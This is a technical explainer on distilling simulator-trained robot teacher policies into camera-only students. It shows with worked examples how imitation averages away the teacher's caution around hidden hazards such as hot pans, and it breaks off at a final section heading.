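# Hazard information that exists only in simulation, and what is lost when robot policies are distilled without it

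## Robot teachers that see the simulator and students that see only camera images

Many robots learn their skills in a simulator, a program that computes how a scene changes as the robot acts in it, before they run on real hardware. A kitchen robot, for example, might learn to carry a frying pan from the stove to the sink while the simulator stores the pan's temperature in memory. In version 2.1.0 of AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, every object is hot, cold or at room temperature, and anything on a lit burner automatically becomes hot. In OmniGibson, another household simulator, temperature is an internal variable that a program can read or overwrite, according to the documentation on *object states*. When the robot moves to a real kitchen and relies on a colour camera, it can no longer read the temperature from memory, and a steel pan at 200 °C can look exactly like the same pan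 at room temperature.

In *iGibson 2.0* (2021), food that has reached its cooking or burning temperature still looks cooked or burnt after it cools, so its appearance depends on the highest temperature it has reached, not its current one. Engineers usually use the simulator's stored temperature during training, and how they use it affects what the finished robot does near a hot pan.

### State, observation and belief

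A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into its next action. The state is everything true of the scene that matters for what happens next: where the pan stands, how hot it is, whether the burner is on. The observation is the part of this that the robot's sensors deliver. When different states can produce the same observation, the robot faces partial observability, and the two identical-looking pans are a case of it. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, pointed out that a simulator holds the full state of the robot and its surroundings, while on a real robot obtaining it is often infeasible. (Their own method showed the state only to the critic, the part of the training algorithm that scores actions.)

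A robot that cannot observe the temperature can still hold a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possible state given everything observed and done so far. Suppose one pan in five on this stove is hot. Before looking, the belief is 0.2 for hot and 0.8 for cold. The camera then picks up a wisp of steam, which appears over half of all hot pans but over only 5% of cold ones, say because a kettle is boiling next to them. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing steam in that state, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

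P(hot, given steam) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

If there had been no steam, the same calculation would put the probability that the pan is hot at 0.10 / 0.86, or about 0.12. An image that is equally likely for a hot and a cold pan leaves the belief at 0.2, however sharp the camera is. Actions also change the belief. If the robot turns off the burner and waits long enough for nine in ten hot pans to cool, the belief that the pan is hot falls from 0.71 to about 0.07.

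### Training the teacher, then the student

The temperature in the simulator's memory is privileged information, meaning it is available during training but not when the robot is deployed. The standard way to use it has two stages.

Engineers first train a teacher, a policy that takes the simulator's exact state as its input. They can do this with reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions in the simulator, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward actions that bring more reward. Or they can use planning, in which a program uses the exact positions of everything in the scene to search for a sequence of motions that reaches the goal without a collision.

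In the second stage, the simulator renders the same scenes as camera images. A second policy, the student, receives these images and whatever else the real robot will measure, such as its joint angles. Training adjusts the student until the action it computes from the image matches the action the teacher computes from the state. This step is called distillation. In this basic version, the student receives no reward and no information about the reasons for the teacher's actions. Engineers then put only the student on the robot.

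### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. The teacher performs the task many times, and at each step the engineers record what the student would have observed and what the teacher did. They then use ordinary supervised learning to train the student to predict the teacher's action from the observation.

The recordings cover only the situations a competent teacher gets into, so one mistake can take the copy into a situation it has no examples of, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the copy errs with probability ε per step on the teacher's own states, it can make as many as T²ε more mistakes than the teacher over a task of T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 extra mistakes, compared with 0.1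 if errors stayed isolated. In the paper's Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a copy that ended up pressed against one had no example of how to get free and often stayed there.

Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the engineers fit a first student to the recordings.
2. The student performs the task. At every state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken there, while the student's own action is the one the robot carries out.
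3. The engineers add these new pairs to the old ones, fit the student again on everything, and repeat.

If the kitchen student knocks the pan askew, the next dataset includes the teacher's actions for grasping it in that position. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that more laps of expert driving did not improve a cloned driver, because the laps were nearly all alike. A driver trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

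*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) shows that where a student's labels come from matters more than how many there are. In the task, a robot arm pushes objects aside to free a target, and the arm itself keeps blocking the camera. A student trained by cloning on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs succeeded in 66.7% of 511 simulated test scenes. A student trained with DAgger, which takes labels at states the student has reached, succeeded in 87.8% with the same number of labels. With over four times as many labels, cloning reached only 78.8% and DAgger reached 90.7%. The teacher, which had the complete state, succeeded in 96.7%.

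DAgger is still limited by the best policy in the class the student is drawn from. It guarantees that the student's cost is at most the teacher's cost plus uTε_N plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards, and ε_N is the error of that best policy. Further rounds bring the student close to the best policy but do not improve the best policy itself.

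In the two-pan example, the teacher grips the cold pan at once and waits beside the hot one. The images are the same, so the dataset pairs one image with two different actions, and no rule based only on the image can produce the right one each time. Labelling more such images only adds more contradictory examples. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that a student in this position learns the statistical average of the teacher's actions. The imitation gap is the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the best copy a student can make with less information.

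Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, ran experiments that separate the two kinds of error. In each of three small simulated tasks, the teacher observed something the student did not, and the teacher always succeeded. They then repeated the training with students that received the teacher's observations. The figures are success rates, which for CollectHealth means the share of boxes collected.

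| Task | What only the teacher observed | Cloning | DAgger | Either method, given the teacher's observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Which of four corners is the goal | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | Obstacles beside and behind the robot | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | Positions of boxes out of view | 0.28 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that the students were not simply bad learners. In Corners, the clone scored about as well as a blind guess among the four corners. DAgger hardly helped in TunnelVision, where the student observes only the three grid cells in front of it and runs into obstacles it has not turned to look at. It helped a great deal in CollectHealth, probably because a run that ends in a wall scores zero there, so practice at recovering from bad positions raises the score, and because the student needs no privileged information to find a box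 once it comes into view. Real tasks mix errors from missing information with errors that practice can correct in much the same way, so a large improvement from DAgger does not show that the missing information has stopped mattering.

### Why engineers split the problem in two

The idea of using extra information during training predates its use in robots. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, named it "learning using privileged information". Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on that work, gives a medical example in which a program must use a patient's current symptoms to predict the outcome of a treatment after one year. During training, the program can also use how the symptoms developed over the first three months. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, described the source of this extra information as an "Intelligent Teacher"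 that can greatly speed up a student's learning.

The patient and the pan examples differ in what the program has to predict. The patient's outcome is a fact about the world, and the extra information only helps a program learn to predict it. In robot distillation, the student has to predict the teacher's action, which the teacher computed from the privileged information, so the target itself depends on things the student cannot observe.

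The two-stage recipe took its familiar form in simulated driving. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, gave their teacher a bird's-eye map with the exact lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The student got a single forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". Their argument was that training a camera-based driver directly mixes up two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act. The teacher gets perception for free and only has to learn to act. After that the student mainly has to learn to see. (This particular teacher learned by imitating the simulator's built-in autopilot, not by reinforcement learning.)

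Chen and colleagues' results complicate this argument, because splitting training into two stages did not help by itself. On one set of routes in an unfamiliar town, direct training reached the goal 20% of the time and plain two-stage training 16%. Having the teacher label the states the student reached, as in DAgger, raised success to 64%. Having it instead supply its action for every possible command, not just the one the car was following, raised success to 96%, and the two together gave 100%. The benefit came from a teacher that engineers can query in any state, which a fixed set of recordings does not allow. This benchmark did not count collisions or red-light violations as failures. Chen and colleagues measured those separately and found at least ten times fewer than with the previous best system in most conditions.

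Speed is the other reason for the split. Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts, and rendering realistic images at every step is slow. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulation is at least ten times slower with images than without. The problem gets worse when the robot's perception relies on a large model. In *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (Mosbach and Behnke, 2025), a robot hand had to pick a requested object out of clutter, using a large image-segmentation model to identify the object. Running that model during reinforcement learning would have taken more computing power than was feasible, so the teacher learned from the object's exact bounding box and a height map of the clutter. The segmentation model was used only once the student began to copy the teacher.

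### The recipe today

This method is still standard, and Mammadov and colleagues introduce it as "a common strategy". Xue and colleagues used it to train a humanoid robot that walks between two tables, puts down one object, picks up another and turns around. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning on 16 graphics processors. It received no images, but its inputs included the positions of the objects and tables and the forces at the fingertips. The student learned on 64 graphics processors from colour images and the robot's joint and motion readings. Its training blended cloning and DAgger, with the teacher controlling half of the simulated runs and the student the other half. Pure cloning had produced a brittle policy that could not correct its mistakes. On the real robot, with no further training, the student completed 54 of 59 consecutive trials.

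The teacher can also be a planner. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) for chores such as putting a mug in the sink. A VLA is a policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions. A motion planner generated about 200,000 demonstrations in simulated kitchens. Baik and Lee then added 22,000 simulated runs by the learned policy itself, because a missed grasp or a badly parked base leads to situations the planner's demonstrations do not cover. In real rooms, the robot completed 54.4% of its subgoals on average, more than a policy fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task. *MolmoB0T* (2026) also trains its camera-based policies on demonstrations from scripted planners in simulation.

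A student that works from images can clearly learn a lot of its teacher's skill. But most of the information that only the humanoid's teacher had was the position of objects in plain view, which a camera can largely recover. Camera images don't show the temperature of a steel pan or the position of a person behind a wall. A teacher with the exact state can steer around one particular pan because that pan is hot. This is selective avoidance, which means avoiding a hazard because one knows it is there. Precaution means slowing down, keeping distance, taking a detour or checking because a hazard might be there, and it makes sense around any pan. The two can look identical to someone watching the teacher, so it is not obvious which of them the student learns.

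## What a simulator knows about danger and how a teacher uses it

A simulator must track heat for a teacher to avoid a pan because it is hot. Household simulators vary widely in which dangers they track, and a teacher learns nothing about the dangers its simulator leaves out.

### The dangers in a simulator's memory

OmniGibson, which runs the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark of 1,000 everyday household activities, supports 34 kinds of object state, the most of any simulator compared here. These include an object's current temperature, the highest temperature it has reached, and whether it is on fire, which makes it heat nearby objects. A program can also look up whether a bottle contains a given liquid, which objects are touching, and which are in the robot's field of view. In Stanford's source code for OmniGibson, objects warm up near a heat source and later return toward the temperature of their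 surroundings.

AI2-THOR models temperature more coarsely than OmniGibson, with only three levels, but it models breakage in more detail. Every portable object has a mass in kilograms, and breakable objects shatter or crack above a force that differs from object to object. OmniGibson's documentation describes no state for a broken object, even though Stanford's object database labels a wine glass breakable.

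*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) describes the fullest source of information about people, a simulator built to study robots and simulated humans in the same house. The robot receives the person's distance and heading at all times, including through walls. Velocity can be calculated from two successive positions. The person's future path is also available, because the simulated human walks the shortest path between a series of random points. One of the scores compares the robot with a hypothetical one that knows the whole path in advance. AI Habitat's *Classes*, a list of the software's components, adds the force the robot applies, in newtons, and an option to end the run when that force passes a threshold.

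LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many vision-language-action models train, has almost none of this information. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a household-hazard benchmark on LIBERO, and so has to use rigid objects with no temperature, contents or damage state.

| | OmniGibson | AI2-THOR | Habitat 3.0 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A number, and its past maximum | Hot, cold or room | – | – |
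| Contents | Which substance, and whether full | Whether filled with liquid | – | – |
| Fragility | – | Breaking force, and whether broken | – | – |
| Contact | Which objects touch | Collisions hard enough to break things | Force the robot applies | Which objects touch |
| People | – | – | Distance and heading | – |

(A dash means that the documentation or paper describes no such state.)

A simulator's gaps limit which hazards researchers study. Chang and colleagues started from 57 candidate hazards in safety standards and insurance surveys and kept 17. They dropped most of the others, such as storms and subsidence, because a tabletop arm cannot cause them, but they dropped chemical burns, gas leaks and burning clothes because LIBERO cannot represent them. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the much richer OmniGibson and still filtered out risks that were very rare or hard to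 simulate. A teacher trained in a simulator without gas can have a perfect safety record there without learning anything about gas hazards.

A missing fact can also make a teacher more careful than it needs to be. None of the four simulators documents whether a wire carries current, so Chang and colleagues count any metal tool in an outlet slot as harm, as if every outlet were live. A teacher trained on that rule would learn to keep tools out of all outlets, including dead ones. If the engineers had left electricity out altogether, the teacher would have learned to ignore outlets. Similarly, a teacher in AI2-THOR cannot treat a pan at 60 °C differently from one at 200 °C if the simulator labels both as hot.

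### What a camera can reveal

At deployment most of these entries disappear. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has this built into its rules: according to Stanford's *Evaluation and Rules*, entrants may train with any privileged information they like, but the policy they submit gets only colour images, depth and the robot's readings of its own body. (The previous year's version of Stanford's *Evaluation and Rules* had a second track that let entrants query the simulator for things like the positions of target objects.)

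How much the robot loses depends on what its camera can recover. It helps to sort hazards into four grades, according to what it would take to bring the robot's belief close to certainty:

- Visible now: the current image is enough. A candle flame is an example.
- Inferable from earlier frames: the current image is not enough, but the images before it are. A pan that the camera saw on a lit burner a minute ago is an example.
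- Revealed by a test or another sensor: no image so far is enough, but a harmless action or an extra instrument would be. A robot can find out whether an opaque bottle is full by lifting it.
- Revealed only by the harm: the one observation that would settle the matter is the injury or damage itself. This is the position of a camera-only robot facing a bare wire that may be live.

The grade depends on the robot and its recent past as much as on the hazard. Giving the robot a voltage tester moves the live wire up a grade. A robot that watched the cooking can infer that a pan is hot, but one that has just entered the kitchen needs a thermal sensor. The bottle's grade depends on what the robot needs to know, since the bottle's weight shows that it is full but not whether it holds water or bleach. Similarly, a robot can see that a glass is made of glass, but it can learn the exact force the glass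 can take only by breaking it.

A person behind a closed door is harder to check for safely. The robot may have seen them walk in, or a microphone may pick up footsteps. Otherwise the obvious test is to open the door, which might hit them. Lu and colleagues give a safer example, a stained plate in a closed cabinet, where the robot can open the cabinet and look at the plate before putting food on it. A test is useful only to the extent that it is safer than the hazard it checks for, so a robot that must open the door to find out should open it slowly.

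In the earlier two-pan calculation, neither the presence nor the absence of steam settled whether a pan was hot. OmniGibson renders steam coming off any object in the "heated" state, so a student trained on those images could learn that hot things always steam, although a hot, dry steel pan does not. Engineers therefore have to grade a hazard by what the real camera will capture, which the rendered image can misrepresent.

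A glowing ring on the stove shows that the burner is on, but not whether the pan is hot. LIBERO's stove shows a red disc when it is on, and a pan placed on the burner covers the disc, so Chang and colleagues drew a ring of flame around the base of the pan to keep the hazard visible. A robot that remembers the red disc can still infer the heat, but someone may have turned the burner off since.

If a robot last saw a person two seconds ago, its earlier frames show that somebody is there but not where they are now. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the person could be anywhere within 2.8 metres of where they were last seen, an area of about 25 square metres if no walls are in the way. This area grows the longer the person is out of view, so for collision purposes they gradually become a hidden hazard.

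### Turning hazard facts into a cost

Access to the simulator's temperature values does not by itself make a teacher careful. The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by the share of goal conditions that hold when the run ends, and breaks ties by simulated time, distance driven and hand movement. A robot that scorched a tablecloth during the run would lose no points unless the goal conditions covered the tablecloth.

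To make a robot cautious, engineers usually add a safety cost, a number that the simulator assigns to harmful events separately from the task reward. With OmniGibson's states, they could set this cost to 1 whenever the robot's rubber fingertips touch an object above 60 °C. The cost should depend on the action as well as the scene. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon et al., 2026) gives the example of a power strip on the floor below a potted plant. Watering the plant is dangerous, but moving the power strip away is not. A cost for going near the power strip would discourage the robot from moving it to safety.

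The simulator also has to check for harm during the run. Lu and colleagues point out that a robot can put an apple on a dirty plate and wipe the plate afterwards, so the final state looks fine. They attach each safety condition to a risky step and check it before or after that step. About a quarter of their 388 risks need action before the step, such as wiping the plate, and the rest need action after it, such as turning off the stove.

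Reward and cost come together in a constrained Markov decision process. This is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and in which the policy has to solve

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here R is the reward and C the safety cost of taking action a in state s at time t, E is the average over many runs, and d is the limit on cost. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant events count for less. The policy should therefore earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, d = 0.05 with a cost of 1 per burn allows roughly one burn in every twenty runs. (Control barrier functions, by contrast, restrict the robot's motion at every step.)

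### How the multiplier makes harm expensive

The Lagrangian method turns this problem with a limit into an ordinary one with a price. It introduces a multiplier λ, which is never negative, and trains the policy to maximise reward − λ × cost. After each round of training it compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The penalty weight on harm rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. The step size η sets how fast the weight changes.

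Suppose a teacher has information that a pan is hot and must carry plates past it by one of three routes. Squeezing past earns 10 points and averages 0.30 contacts per run. Leaving a 5 cm gap takes slightly longer and earns 9.5 points, with 0.04 contacts. A 20 cm gap earns 8 points, with no contacts. The limit is 0.05 contacts per run, and η is 4. The middle columns give each route's reward after the penalty, and the teacher takes the route with the highest.

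| Round | λ | Squeeze past | 5 cm gap | 20 cm gap | Contacts per run | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 9.50 | 8.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 9.70 | 9.46 | 8.00 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 9.40 | 9.42 | 8.00 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

In the first two rounds the teacher squeezes past and exceeds the contact limit, so the penalty λ rises by 1 each time. In the third round, leaving a 5 cm gap scores slightly higher. Its contact rate is just under the limit, so λ starts to fall, and by round 5 squeezing past scores higher again, which raises λ to 2.92. After that, the teacher repeatedly leaves the gap for 25 rounds and then squeezes past for one, averaging exactly 0.05 contacts per run.

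A real network changes gradually and would usually settle between the two routes, but it would also tend to cause as much harm as the limit allows. The safest route would become the best choice only if λ passed 37.5, and λ never comes close to that. With a limit of zero, λ would keep rising until it passed 37.5.

### Selective avoidance and precaution

Now suppose the robot must pick up the pan, and one pan in five is hot. Grasping it at once earns 10 points, and waiting long enough for a hot pan to cool earns 6. Grasping a hot pan counts as 1 toward the limit, which is again 0.05.

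A teacher that reads the temperature grasps cold pans immediately and waits for hot ones to cool. It averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 points at no safety cost. A robot cannot do this if hot and cold pans look the same in its camera image. If it always grasps immediately, its safety cost is 0.2, four times the limit. Without some way of checking the temperature, its best option is to grasp immediately in a random quarter of its runs and wait in the rest. It then averages 7 points, and its safety cost equals the limit.

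The teacher shows selective avoidance, while the second robot waits as a precaution. A teacher that knows the temperature gains nothing from precaution, because waiting beside a cold pan would lose it 4 points and prevent no harm. The better the teacher's information, the less reason it has to act as a careful person does when unsure. A teacher with full knowledge and a perfect safety record may never have slowed down for a cold pan.

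Engineers can test whether the teacher's caution is selective or precautionary by overwriting the temperature in the simulator. They switch the pan from cold to hot, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and compare the teacher's two actions. If the actions differ, the caution is at least partly selective. If the teacher slows down both times, it is precaution. Counting burns would not distinguish the two, because either can bring the count to zero.

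If a robot must grasp one of two identical pans, exactly one of which is hot, and grasping the hot one has a cost of 1, the lowest possible expected cost is 0 if the robot knows the temperatures and 0.5 if it doesn't. A cost estimate that assumes the robot will know which pan is hot is therefore too low for a robot that won't. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies constrained problems in which the agent acts on a belief, concludes instead that agents without privileged information underestimate future risk. But its argument uses the same equation for costs as for rewards, in which the agent takes the action with the largest value. A robot trying to stay safe takes the action with the smallest cost, which reverses the inequality behind that conclusion.

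A teacher that knows exactly where hazards are can also pass closer to them. If the simulator penalizes only contact, a gap of a millimetre is penalized no more than a gap of a metre, and the shorter route usually earns more reward. The teacher must leave room for errors in its arm's movement, but not for errors in locating the pan. Suppose the arm errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A gap of 2 cm is then four standard deviations, and the teacher touches the pan about three times in 100,000 passes. Now suppose a student copies the path perfectly but locates the pan from camera images, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. Its combined error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 cm, so with the same 2 cm gap it touches the pan about once in ten passes.

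### Whether a larger margin is enough

The natural fix is to give the teacher a larger margin by penalizing it for coming within, say, 6.3 cm of a hot pan instead of only for touching it. In the example just given, this puts four standard deviations of the student's combined error between the arm and the pan, which brings the student back down to about three contacts in 100,000. When the camera shows that a hazard exists and only its exact position is uncertain, a wider margin has little downside and is probably the first thing to try.

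A safety margin is less reliable when the hazard moves. Puig and colleagues gave a hand-written controller a map of the house and the person's current location, and had it back away whenever the person came within 1.5 metres. It still collided with the person in 52% of runs. Their learned policy, which had the person's position but no map, collided in 51%. Part of the reason is that the robot has to follow the person at a distance of one to two metres, so a much wider margin would make it fail the task. The controller's margin is also based on where the person is now, so it doesn't account for where they will be a second later.

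The problem is worse for hidden hazards, because the margin depends on the same hidden information as before, such as whether a pan is hot. A teacher that keeps 6.3 cm from hot pans and grasps cold ones still takes two different actions for the same image. A wider margin only increases the difference between those actions.

Engineers can remove that difference by penalizing the teacher for coming close to any pan, whatever its temperature. A student could copy the resulting precaution because it no longer depends on anything the camera can't detect. But a robot sometimes has to pick up a pan, and it can't do that from 6.3 cm away. For objects it has to touch, the caution must take another form, such as waiting or checking first. At a closed door, it means slowing down. But if the teacher's input shows that the corridor behind the door is empty, it gains nothing by slowing down unless engineers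 penalize speed at every door, whether or not someone is behind it.

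## What imitation does with information the student lacks

When a teacher treats hot and cold pans differently and the student cannot tell them apart, what the student learns depends on the loss, the number that training minimizes. With the usual losses, the student learns an average of the teacher's actions, weighted by how often each one occurs, regardless of how much harm a wrong action would cause.

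### The best copy is an average

A policy that chooses from a list of actions outputs a probability for each one. Engineers usually train such policies with cross-entropy loss, which at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the teacher's action. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best student under this loss plays the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to it:

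student(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) × teacher(a | s)

Here a is an action, o is the student's observation, and the sum runs over every state s that produces o. P(s | o) is the share of training examples with observation o in which the true state was s. If hazards are as common in training as in the real world, this share is a robot's belief in s after observing o.

The proof is short. Take all the training examples with observation o. The student cannot tell them apart, so it must give the same probabilities, q(a), in all of them. Write p(a) for the teacher's average probability of action a across these examples. The student's average loss on them is then −Σ p(a) log q(a), which depends on the teacher only through the average. This loss splits into two parts:

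−Σ p(a) log q(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The student cannot change the first part. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the average. This holds for each observation separately.

The formula also shows that imitation loses nothing when the teacher acts the same way in all the states that share an observation, because the average is then the teacher's own behaviour. In Mammadov and colleagues' version of this condition, the teacher's action must not depend on its extra information once the student's observation is fixed.

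### Steering left, steering right and going straight

Engineers often train a student to output continuous values, such as steering angles and joint speeds, by minimising the squared difference from the teacher's. Let ā be the teacher's average action for one observation and x the student's output. The average squared error is (x − ā)² plus the variance of the teacher's actions. The student cannot change the variance, so its best output is ā. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the same fact for a student with memory, whose best output is the expected value of the teacher's action given the whole history.

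Suppose a large box blocks a robot's path, and a person is equally likely to be standing out of view behind its left or right corner. The teacher knows which corner and steers 30 degrees the other way. The student sees only the box, so its best output is the average of 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. It drives straight into the box, which the teacher never does.

Where the teacher's actions differ only in how careful they are, averaging dilutes the caution. Suppose the teacher drives through doorways at 1 metre per second when nobody is behind the door and at 0.2 when somebody is, and somebody is there one time in fifty. A student trained to minimise the squared difference from the teacher's speed drives through every doorway at 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.984 metres per second. If it is trained to minimise the absolute difference instead, the best output is the median, 1 metre per second,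 so the student never slows down.

Engineers can avoid averaging left and right turns into an impossible middle course by using a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, so left and right turns stay separate. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) trains such a policy for driving. In a test where the same input had several valid actions, the policy's average error was 85% lower than that of behavior cloning with squared error.

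Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, with a drone that can pass a tree on either side. Their network proposes several short flight paths, scores each one and uses the scores to pick one. In forests and snowy mountains, the drone did not crash on any flight at 3 or 5 metres per second.

Both methods work well when either side is safe, or when the camera shows which side is safe. Neither gives the robot the hidden person's location. A diffusion policy trained on the box example would commit to one side, but the person would be on that side half the time.

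### A hot pan, worked through

A pan is hot with probability 0.1 and looks the same hot or cold. Grasping it with bare fingers earns 1 point if it is cold and −20 if it is hot. Using a tool is slower and always earns 0.6. The teacher grasps the cold pans and uses the tool on the hot ones, averaging 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 points.

According to the averaging formula, the student grasps with probability 0.9 and uses the tool with probability 0.1. Its choice doesn't depend on the pan's temperature, so it touches a hot pan in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of trials. Its bare grasps average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1 points, and its overall average is 0.9 × (−1.1) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.93 points.

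Always using the tool would earn 0.6. The student doesn't need to know the temperature to do that, and its training data contains plenty of examples of tool use. But imitation training pushes it away from this policy, as a comparison of four possible students shows:

| Bare grasps | Imitation loss | Trials with a hot pan touched | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.47 | 9.9% | −1.08 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 9.0% | −0.93 |
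| 50% | 0.69 | 5.0% | −0.25 |
| 1% | 4.15 | 0.1% | 0.58 |

The student that nearly always uses the tool earns the most points but has by far the worst imitation loss. An engineer choosing between these students by loss would pick the second and reject the safest.

### Why severity drops out

Suppose grasping a hot pan costs 2,000 points instead of 20. The teacher already avoids every hot pan, so its behavior doesn't change, and neither does the training data or the student trained on it. The student still grasps a hot pan in 9% of trials, but its average score falls from −0.93 to about −179.

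Raising the penalty weight λ in the teacher's training fails for the same reason, because a higher penalty for harm does not change a teacher that causes none. The severity of harm can affect the student only by changing what the teacher does. For instance, if a higher penalty made the teacher use the tool on lukewarm pans as well, the student would use it a little more often.

Imitation preserves the least caution for rare hazards, which include many of the worst ones. If a share p of pans is hot, a robot that always grasps will touch a hot pan in a share p of trials. A student that copies a perfect teacher grasps with probability 1 − p, so it touches a hot pan in a share p × (1 − p) of trials. Copying therefore lowers contact from 10% to 9% when one pan in ten is hot, but only from 0.1% to 0.0999% when one in a thousand is.

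A robot that maximised its points would weigh how often a hazard occurs against how severe it is. If it believes the pan is hot with probability b, a bare grasp is worth 1 − 21b points, so it should use the tool when b exceeds about 1.9%. With the 2,000-point penalty, the threshold drops to 0.02%.

Reinforcement learning can take the stakes into account in this way. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must choose between an apple and a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points, and the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. Always choosing the banana earns the most, an average of 3.0 points, and an agent trained on reward with each fruit correct at these rates learned to do that. A student copying a teacher that knew the answer would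 choose the apple 70% of the time and average about 2.4 points.

Averaging is harmless when outcomes are being averaged. Suppose engineers took a cost estimate like the one in Loquercio and colleagues' drone and trained it on the pan data with squared error. It would settle at −1.1 points for a bare grasp and 0.6 for the tool, and a robot choosing the higher number would use the tool every time. But the robot would then be learning from the results of actions, not only from the teacher's choices.

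### Showing the hazard more often

Engineers might try to reduce contact with hot pans by including more of them in training. If half the training pans are hot, the student uses the tool half the time. In a real kitchen, where one pan in ten is hot, it then touches a hot pan in 5% of trials instead of 9%. However, it also spends time fetching a tool for half of the cold pans, and its average score is still negative, at −0.25. If 99% of the training pans are hot, contact falls to 0.1%, but the student uses the tool on nearly everything that looks like a pan.

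So far the student has picked its actions at random according to their probabilities. Engineers can instead have the robot always take the most likely action, which makes its behaviour more predictable. When 10% of the training pans are hot, the most likely action is always the bare grasp, so contact rises to 10%, the average score falls to −1.1, and the student keeps none of the teacher's caution. When more than half of the training pans are hot, the same rule makes the robot use the tool every time.

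Engineers can use this sudden switch to put severity back into the student's decisions. Using the tool on a cold pan loses 0.4 points, while grasping a hot one loses 20.6 points compared with using the tool, which is 51.5 times as many. If engineers give each hot-pan example 51.5 times the weight in the training loss, a student that takes the most likely action will use the tool exactly when the pan's true probability of being hot is above 1.9%, which is the right threshold. It would still use its bare fingers on a pan hanging from a wall hook if such pans were hot only one time in a thousand.

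The weighting works only if the engineers know how bad each mistake is and which examples involve a hazard. It is also exact only for a choice between two actions. With a dozen possible actions, and mistakes whose consequences appear many steps later, there is no single weight to apply, and the engineers would do better to train on the consequences directly.

Training data with too many hazards can also make a robot too cautious. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car and black ice, which is rare and hard to spot. If a training program repeatedly shows the car icy roads because they are difficult, the car may come to expect ice and drive very slowly in fair weather. The problem arises only for facts the robot can't work out. A car that could see the ice would drive slowly on icy roads and normally on dry ones, however often it had met each in training.

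The experiments put a simulated racing car on tracks with invisible ice patches, where it could neither brake nor accelerate. One method chose training tracks by how much the car still had to learn from them. It showed the car less ice than random selection did, the opposite of the feared outcome, and had the lowest average score in every test. An improved version showed more ice but calculated the consequences of each action in a second simulator, which redrew the icy patches with realistic probabilities given what the car had experienced. At realistic ice rates it scored 616, about the same as the 618 scored by a method that never exaggerated the ice. With ice on 40% of the track, it scored 195, compared with 75.

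This solution depends on reward. The equivalent in distillation would be to redraw the pan's temperature at the realistic rate before querying the teacher for an action. The teacher would then choose the bare grasp 90% of the time, and the student would have the same problem as before.

### When the safe action is one the teacher never takes

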